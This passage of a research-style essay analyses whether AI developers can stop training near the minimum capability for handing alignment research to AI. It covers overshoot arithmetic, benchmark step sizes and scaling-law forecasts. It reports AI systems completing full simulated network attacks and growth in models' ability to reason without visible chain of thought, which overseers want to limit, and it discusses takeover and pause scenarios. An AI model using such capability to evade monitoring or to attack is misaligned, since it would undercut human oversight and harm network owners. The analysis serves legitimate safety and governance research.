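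Now add two errors. Tests understate each model by an elicitation gap of g points, so the developer thinks a model is adequate only when its true level is at least g above the minimum. The developer then trains k more generations before it acts, because it doubts the result or because managers put off the handoff. Both errors push the overshoot upwards. It now falls between g + kD and g + (k + 1)D, and its average is

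g + kD + D/2.

With D = 4, g = 1 and k = 1, the average overshoot is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 points. The smallest possible overshoot is 5 points, so every case misses a range 3 points wide. The table keeps W at 3 and changes the other quantities.

| Step D | Gap g | Delay k | Overshoot | Average | Chance of missing the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 50% |
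| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 to 8 | 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 to 9 | 7 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 0% |

Delay is the biggest problem. When a step is longer than the range is wide, one extra generation guarantees a miss, even with perfect tests. In the last row, the same two errors are harmless because the steps are short, so one generation of delay adds only 1 point.

The calculation leaves out a lot:

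- It gives every step the same size. Steps could grow if AI is already speeding up research, or a developer could choose to take smaller ones.
- It fixes the minimum, although extra training in the lagging skills could lower it. It also fixes W, although a company that uses a delay to improve its alignment methods may widen the range.
- It assumes that the tests always read low. If they read high, the developer stops too early, which costs time but is easier to put right.
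- It ignores the option of going back to an earlier model, which would undo some of the harm from delay if the developer realised its mistake in time.
- It counts a miss of a tenth of a point the same as a miss of six points, when the danger probably rises gradually.

Most of these omissions could change the result in either direction, so the calculation can't be used to estimate how likely a real developer is to miss. But it shows that errors too small to cause a miss on their own can add up to one.

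### Stopping well short

By the same arithmetic, a developer that must never exceed the range should train another model only if the current test reading plus g + (k + 1)D is no higher than the top of the range. With D = 4, W = 3, g = 1 and k = 1, it has to stop once a model tests less than 6 points below the minimum. If its estimate of the minimum could be 10 points too high, it has to stop 10 points earlier. Either way, it stops with a model that can't do the job. So a cautious developer that faces large steps would have to give up on handing over to an AI, at least until it could take smaller steps or improve its alignment methods.

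A single company would gain little by stopping there while its rivals continued. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of MIRI's technical governance team therefore propose an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. Much of the proposal concerns verification because the two sides don't trust each other. The agreement is meant to address war and misuse as well as misaligned AI, so the case for it doesn't depend entirely on overshoot.

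The critic from the October 2025 essay also favours stopping. The critic doesn't think companies should be allowed to continue in the hope that AI can enhance humans who then solve alignment, but might accept narrow AIs for human enhancement if a treaty could define them without large loopholes. Greenblatt replies that he isn't arguing about whether companies should continue. He claims that, given the situation, extra effort on aligning the first adequate AIs substantially reduces the risk. Supporters of the two positions can agree on much, and the AI Futures Project, which published Greenblatt's roadmap for a rushed company, considers the government-led delay in *AI 2040* plausible enough to aim for.

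Stopping early has its own dangers. In an online debate about when to pause, one participant argued that limits on large training runs would push researchers towards more efficient algorithms. He expected that within ten years people could build a self-improving AI in a small private data centre, and then on a home computer. He preferred to continue until AI was strong enough to help make the world safe, and then pause. Scher and colleagues' proposal partly addresses the problem of better algorithms by restricting research as well as computing power, but research would be harder to inspect than data centres.

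Another participant worried about the same build-up of better algorithms but drew a different conclusion. He thought a pause two or three years before AI could take over would probably help, while one that began only six to twelve months before might do harm, because by then a single tenfold increase in computing power or a few new algorithms could be enough to make a takeover possible. This is a reason to pause earlier rather than near the minimum, when a takeover might be close.

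A third participant thought that governments and companies would need about three years to prepare for a pause, and considered even that estimate optimistically short. On that view, someone who wants to stop only at the last safe moment has to start preparing years before anyone can say when that moment will be.

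## How large the steps between models have been

The worked example of overshoot used an invented step size. Past releases provide real step sizes, although no public test measures skill at alignment research itself. Existing tests mostly cover coding, mathematics, cyberattacks and puzzles, and their results differ on how abruptly capability has risen.

### Steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The broadest measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, quoted earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, puts many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) on one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a common version of the method, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a measures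 how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by about 6 points a year.

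The table shows the gain in score between successive models from the same developer, alongside the gain that 14 points a year would have produced over the same number of days. It leaves out small and specialised variants and a few minor updates.

| Step | Days between releases | Points gained | Points expected from the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: o1 to o3 | 120 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
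| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 126 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 84 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 49 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to 3.7 Sonnet | 125 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 | 87 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 | 75 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 111 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
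| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

The median step is 3.2 points, a little under three months of progress at the trend rate. The largest is 7.5 points. According to the regression quoted earlier, most of these steps are smaller than the gain from one doubling of compute, and all are much smaller than the gain from the tenfold increase that *AI 2027* imagines. The steps are small partly because companies now release models so often. A company that released one model a year and kept to the trend would take steps of 14 points.

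Many of the steps are also smaller than the error in measuring them. Epoch's 90% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 153.3 to 156.6, and for Opus 4.7 from 154.1 to 157.7, so nobody can tell from the index whether Opus 4.7 is better. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is clearer, because their intervals don't overlap.

Whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was a big step depends on the model it is compared with. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives it a score of 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, a score of 162. That is about twice the gain the trend would give in eight weeks. But GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of OpenAI's April model, already had 161.7 in Epoch's table. Astra's lead of about 4 points over it took 133 days, in which the trend would have added 5. (Scores differ slightly between editions of the table;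 Sol has 161.1 in the earlier one.) Epoch's 90% band for a record-setting model released on the same day as Astra ran from 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra was near the middle.

Reasoning models brought the biggest departure from trend in these data. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129.1 in August 2024 and o1 scored 142.7 in December, a gain of 13.6 points in 133 days, with the preview version of o1 roughly halfway between them. DeepSeek gained 6.6 points in 25 days from V3 to R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of the four, two separate lines fit best, with reasoning models getting a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast. In Epoch's September fit, the two lines are about 4.7 points apart on the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

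So a change of method once let a developer make, in a little over four months, progress that would take nearly a year at today's rate. The fourth measure in Epoch's April study, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch notes that the other three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data on the fourth measure, so it could have missed an acceleration. Still, the result matters for alignment research, because a computer can't check much of that work in the same way.

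### Steps in time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and then runs an AI agent on each task six times. It fits a logistic curve to the results to estimate the agent's probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, and that an agent usually finishes a task much faster than a person would.

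On this measure, a new model's horizon can be a multiple of its predecessor's. METR's table of January 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. When Opus 4.6 came out in February, Aigazine reported METR's first estimate as about 14.5 hours, 2.7 times as long. The 95% interval ran from 6 hours to nearly 98, or from slightly longer than the central estimate for Opus 4.5 to 18 times as long. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours.

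In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, to its chart, but warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It lists Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it has not measured. METR's chart therefore gives no reliable step sizes for the period in which other measures jumped.

The earlier trend is steadier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, a developer releasing a model every two months would lengthen its horizon by about 40% each time. Given Epoch's 14 points a year, five points on the index correspond roughly to one doubling of the horizon. Opus 4.6 fits this fairly well, scoring five points higher than Opus 4.5 with a horizon a little more than twice as long. A step that looks modest on the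 index can therefore mean that an AI completes tasks twice as long.

METR measures horizons on self-contained tasks that a program can score, and its agents do worse on messier ones. It expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of conceptual safety research.

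### The measures that jumped

AISI applies the same method to cyberattacks. In its narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, and AISI reports the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded both" trends, and said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

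The earlier trend didn't depend on any one model, since the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The new results are less precise because the tasks have become too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per task. The model is therefore above the trend, but it is hard to say how far.

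AISI also builds larger simulations, called cyber ranges, in which an AI that has already gained access to a small, undefended company network must carry out a full attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of these on average. Computing reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 matched that rate. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

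A third abrupt change came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. They come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was 0.50% around the benchmark's launch in March 2026. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16% on the official set-up, according to a post by Strands Agents, an agent-software project, about its own tools. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%, less than six months after the benchmark's launch.

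The jump for a single developer is more relevant here. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same standard set-up, so OpenAI's score rose by 55 percentage points between Sol and Astra, which were released eight weeks apart. The two models are 4 points apart on Epoch's index. ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but does not consider it artificial general intelligence. With a different set-up designed around OpenAI's own features, Astra scored 99.9%. On the standard set-up, its score varied from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed, and even the lowest score was more than double Sol's.

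Reasoning out of human sight is a narrower skill that jumped, and its limits are part of Redwood Research's case for a weaker AI. *Think Fast*, an earlier study, measured how long a problem a model can solve without writing out any reasoning, again by the time people need to solve it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* runs Astra on that study's tasks and puts its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The earlier study's median forecast was 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra is close to the top of what those tasks can measure, so the exact figure is uncertain. But if the estimate is about right, the ability that overseers most want to limit grew much faster than general capability.

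### How a smooth average can contain jumps

Part of the explanation is that an average hides changes in individual skills. Lee splits Epoch's index into mathematics and software versions. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored only 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167 despite being two points below Astra overall. Astra's gains over Sol vary even more from test to test. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 65.7% to 72.6%. On two tests of exploiting software weaknesses, Willison lists rises from 78.5% to 100% and from 30.3% to 42.4%. Including ARC-AGI-3, the gains on these four tests range from 7 to 55 points.

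The choice of tests even affected whether Astra showed any improvement over Sol on a general index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, an early account of the index kept by the firm Artificial Analysis, described Astra's performance as similar to Sol's. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra a 6-point lead over the same model on a revised version of the index, which used a different mixture of tests.

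Item response theory gives a second reason. The formula above is S-shaped, so scores on a test whose questions are all about equally hard stay near zero while models are too weak for it, then climb quickly. If a equals 1, a model whose ability is 1.5 units below the questions' difficulty gets 18% of them right, and one whose ability is 1.5 units above gets 82%. Scores can jump like this even if ability rises at a constant speed. ARC Prize noticed something like this in its games, where a model that has worked out the rules usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Its score then depends mostly on how many games it has understood, with little credit for partial understanding.

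A third reason applies to long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model completes each with the same probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. The probability of finishing is p^32, and the average number of steps completed is p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p).

| Reliability at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 96.3% | 30% | 18 |
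| 98.4% | 60% | 25 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

A rise in per-step reliability from 90% to 95% increases the chance of finishing more than fivefold. Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 finishes in ten attempts to 6 requires per-step reliability to rise only from about 96.3% to 98.4%. Calling this a small improvement is a little misleading, because it cuts the failure rate per step by more than half. But testing the steps one at a time would have shown a gain of only two percentage points, even though the number of completed attacks doubled.

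The formula doesn't fit AISI's results perfectly. An average of 16 steps corresponds to a per-step reliability of about 95.3%. At that rate Opus 4.6 should have finished about one attempt in five, but it never finished one. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a few hard ones probably stopped Opus 4.6 every time. A model that learns to pass such a step will show an even sharper jump than the formula gives. Real agents can also notice a mistake and try again, which reduces the effect of any single failure.

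Taking over alignment research is also a long task whose steps depend on one another. A project can involve choosing a question, designing an experiment, running it, spotting an error and judging what the result means, and a serious mistake at any step can spoil it. If handoff works this way, a developer could see its models' component skills improve steadily while finishing a project unaided went from rare to routine in one or two releases. A developer that wants warning should test the components as well as the whole, though this helps less with components that nobody can score.

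### Did 2026 break the trend?

The strongest evidence for a break comes from cyberattacks, where AISI found two models from different companies above its trend within weeks. The strongest evidence against a break is Epoch's index, on which the best public score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 15 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. This is slightly faster than Epoch's 14.

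A single large step would not meet Anthropic's test for a break, which requires a sustained twofold acceleration, or about 28 points a year on Epoch's index. Public scores are rising far more slowly than that. The test would also be slow to detect an acceleration, which makes it hard for a developer to stop in time. If progress doubled in speed, the best score would rise above the old trend by about 1.2 points a month. The upper edge of Epoch's band was 5.5 points above the trend line in early September, so a record model could stay inside the band for nearly five months after the change. At the 2026 pace of releases, a company might train two or three more models in that time.

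In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, and that forecasts built on METR's time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work. His main evidence is internal data from OpenAI and Google. He writes that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

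Naam's data come partly from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Taken at face value, these figures put the 50% horizon for this work below about three hours, whereas a model from February had a horizon of more than 12 hours on METR's tasks. Naam therefore has a good case about the level of capability.

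Naam's case on the rate of growth is weaker. In October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At those low success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend would have roughly tripled it, so growth on real work is slower than on the benchmark but of roughly the same order. Naam's stricter threshold and shorter period could both explain the difference. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, which could bias the figures in either direction.

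The agents in OpenAI's data are also uneven. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of coding tasks for the systems that run them. Later models still have gaps of this kind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

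These results support the case for stopping near the minimum, because if real work improves more slowly than benchmarks, a developer has more time between the first signs of an adequate AI and the arrival of one far beyond it. They also suggest that the minimum adequate level is well above today's best models on the general scale. By the time a developer reaches it, AI may already have changed the pace of progress, which would make step sizes from 2025 and 2026 weaker evidence about the steps near that level.

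### Public releases and models inside the company

The first table only compares models that anyone could buy. The steps between a developer's internal models can differ in timing and size. The clearest example is the 4.8-point step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, which were released 12 days apart. Anthropic can't have trained a much better model in under two weeks, and Mythos Preview, which had already gone to AISI for testing, was running by April. The short gap reflects when the company chose to release its models.

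Epoch's September table has no score for Mythos Preview. The model scored 159.2 in April on Anthropic's own version of the index, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. But Anthropic's scores are on a different scale from Epoch's because the company adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with few links to the public ones, according to hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's system card, in *Epoch AI*. The best-known jump of 2026 therefore has no public measurement on the broadest index.

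AISI's second result for Mythos Preview came from a newer checkpoint of the same model, with no public release in between. The newer checkpoint finished the 32-step attack at twice the rate of the earlier one. AISI concluded that later versions of one model can meaningfully change its estimates of the frontier. A developer trying to stop at a particular level can therefore face more than one step in capability within a single training run.

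In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the series as almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Epoch's index rose by 27 points over the same period, so on this reading almost all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training and from the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Perplexity improved a lot between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and is better still in a model that OpenAI has not released.

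Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little held-out text. Perplexity also reflects only pretraining, and it can change with the training data or the way text is split into tokens. If the leap is real, a stronger base model could gain more from later training.

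The first public evidence doesn't show an unusual step. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and by 6.2 on OpenAI's own follow-up test, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI also classed the new model as "High" for AI self-improvement under its safety framework. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that this is the first such model it has deployed externally. An internal model may therefore have reached that level earlier, and OpenAI's perplexity chart already includes an internal model with a stronger base.

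## Whether the size of the next step can be predicted

Large steps would matter less if developers could forecast them. If OpenAI could predict what further training would do to its unreleased model with the stronger base, for example, it could choose a run that would end inside the acceptable range or cancel one that would end above it. Developers can already forecast one property of a model very well before they train it, but that property isn't skill at research.

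### Scaling laws

The property is loss, the quantity that pretraining reduces. For each piece of text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, and developers average this over a large body of text. (Perplexity, the measure OpenAI published in November, is e raised to the power of the average loss.) A scaling law is a formula that relates loss to the resources that go into training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it as

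L(C) = aC^b + c.

C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because no model can predict text perfectly. If b were −0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about a fifth of the loss above c. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, OpenAI used the formula to predict the final loss without looking at partial results, and the prediction was accurate.

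*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model's loss can be predictable even when its skills are not. It compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Any one skill affects only a tiny part of the average loss. Suppose that one piece of text in 100,000 depends on three-digit addition, and that a model's loss on those pieces falls from 3 to 0.1 as it learns to add. Its average loss falls by about 0.00003, which is too little to notice on a chart.

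GPT-3's accuracy at addition rose abruptly with model size. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got under 1% of three-digit sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

OpenAI also tried to forecast a skill. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The predictions were accurate for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because its method works only if every smaller model solves each problem at least once, given enough attempts. It can't fit a trend to pass rates of zero. A developer near the minimum has the same problem, since it wants to know when a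 model will first do work that earlier models couldn't.

OpenAI wrote that certain capabilities "remain hard to predict". On one test, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI planned to register forecasts for more capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

### Are sudden abilities real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. By that definition, nobody can predict it by extending the trend from smaller models. One of the paper's examples shows how specialists can misread performance that stays flat as models grow. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested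 that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google later got above chance with a much larger model, without the significant design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, replied that such jumps come from how researchers score answers. In their simple model, the probability of getting one piece of an answer right is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that piece. If an answer has n pieces and scores only when all of them are right, and mistakes are independent, the probability of scoring is e^(−nℓ). The table uses a five-piece answer and assumes that the loss halves each time the model becomes ten times larger.

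| Relative size of model | Loss per piece | Chance that each piece is right | Average number of pieces right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.4 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 4.1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 4.5 | 61% |

The average number of correct pieces rises steadily, but the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero for two rows and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and seem unable to do the task. Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they used more test questions, even the small versions did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, a multiple-choice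 grade and an exact match, neither of which gives partial credit.

This doesn't explain every case. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved while the scores stayed near chance. That fits Schaeffer's account, but it didn't tell them at what size the scores would rise sharply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two sets of exam questions and found the same tipping point in accuracy as in a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that scoring explains some of the reported jumps. Researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures, and inside the networks, during single training runs.

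Luck also affects the size of the next step. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition many times, changing only the random seed, which sets things such as a network's starting values. The results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, notes that improvement looks gradual across many runs taken together. But a developer usually trains a frontier model once, so it would see only one of the possible results. It isn't clear that addition experiments tell us much about frontier models, and repeating a frontier run to find out would be very expensive.

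Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case, a developer that wants to stop at the minimum would still face the jump, because it needs an all-or-nothing result. An unchecked safety project, like the 32-step attack, fails if one part goes badly wrong. Counting the correct parts makes a smoother chart but doesn't change when the model becomes able to do the whole job.

The smooth measure is still useful for forecasting. A developer that had seen losses of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 could forecast 0.2 for the next model, which implies a 37% chance of a perfect answer on a job with five pieces. But the developer would have to know how many pieces the job has, and errors in the forecast success rate grow with that number. If the true loss is lower than forecast by δ, the true success rate on a job with n pieces is e^(nδ) times the forecast. With δ = 0.01, the model succeeds about 5% more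 often than forecast on a job with five pieces, and more than seven times as often on a job with 200.

### Forecasts from smaller models and earlier checkpoints

Recent tests of how well people can predict particular skills have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough with pretraining loss to extrapolate. On the rest, scores jumped, fell, rose and then fell, or followed no clear trend. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. Scores on one set of common-sense questions followed a clean trend in one study but went up and down in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. Multiple-choice tests are particularly hard to predict, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier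 AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that models give to the wrong options.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) did better by predicting accuracy directly from compute. The researchers kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed and used the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α depend on the benchmark. They fitted it to smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

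*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of an open model with 7 billion parameters to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps of the same run. Patel and colleagues give the model an expert's written solution and measure, word by word, how well the model's own predictions agree with it. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the crucial steps when it sees them. They compare their forecasts with forecasts from loss and from compute.

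| Forecast | Distance | Average error in accuracy | Largest error on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, from smaller models | up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Patel and colleagues, from agreement with experts | about 18 times the compute | 2.4 points | 6.9 points |
| The same checkpoints, from loss | about 18 times the compute | 5.9 points | 13.1 points |
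| The same checkpoints, from compute | about 18 times the compute | 5.5 points | 12.9 points |

An average error of about two points is small for extrapolations this long. By the regression quoted earlier, 6.7 times as much compute would add about 12 points on Epoch's index, nearly four times the median step between recent releases. However, a good fit to early data doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. On one benchmark, all three of Patel's methods fitted the early checkpoints well, but the forecast from loss missed by 9 points.

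Most of these benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions or short problems, which are very different from a research project. Patel and colleagues haven't yet shown that their method can forecast accuracy on hard reasoning problems. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because the results were too noisy, so their formula also works only once a skill has appeared. The comparison with experts might avoid this limitation, but it requires expert solutions, and in much of alignment research the experts disagree about what a good solution would be.

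Small experiments also need more care than researchers usually give them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for scaling laws in models with as few as 4 million parameters. They found no law when they tried 4 training settings at each size, and needed 256 settings to get an accurate one. Even then, extrapolating the loss compounded small errors. They are more optimistic about using small models for qualitative questions, such as which of two designs will work better at scale. They also rely on an earlier finding that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if the pretraining data stay the same, but developers often change the data from one generation to the next.

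### When the training method changes

All these forecasts assume that the large model is made in much the same way as the small ones, which is rarely true at frontier developers. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 set a record on Epoch AI's index, scoring 150 against the previous best of 147.5, held by o3-pro. A forecast from total training compute would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

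Compute predicts capability less well when algorithms improve, because the same compute then produces a more capable model. For example, the two most influential studies of scaling laws disagreed about how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. Developers who followed the earlier study trained models on too little text. Once they corrected this, the same compute produced a better model, so a forecast based on the earlier method would have been too low. Effective compute is meant to account for such improvements, but developers can only adjust for a new method after measuring how much it helps.

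Reinforcement learning makes the size of the next step harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining often brings out abilities the model already had, so models with similar compute can differ widely in ability. OpenAI's perplexity figures are consistent with this. On Mowshowitz's reading, they barely changed for three years while the company's models improved a great deal.

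Reinforcement learning has scaling laws of its own. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a run of 100,000 GPU-hours whose final result closely matched a curve that the researchers had extrapolated from its early stages. The curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the average score on held-out problems at compute C, R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the score is halfway to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. The ceiling is hard to estimate from early results. While C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is roughly (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B, so a high ceiling with a large C_mid can give about the same early gains as a low ceiling with a small C_mid. For example, with R₀ = 0 and B = 1, a run with a ceiling of 60% and C_mid = 10 scores 10.0% at C = 2, and a run with a ceiling of 90% and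 C_mid = 15 scores 10.6%. At C = 100, they score 55% and 78%.

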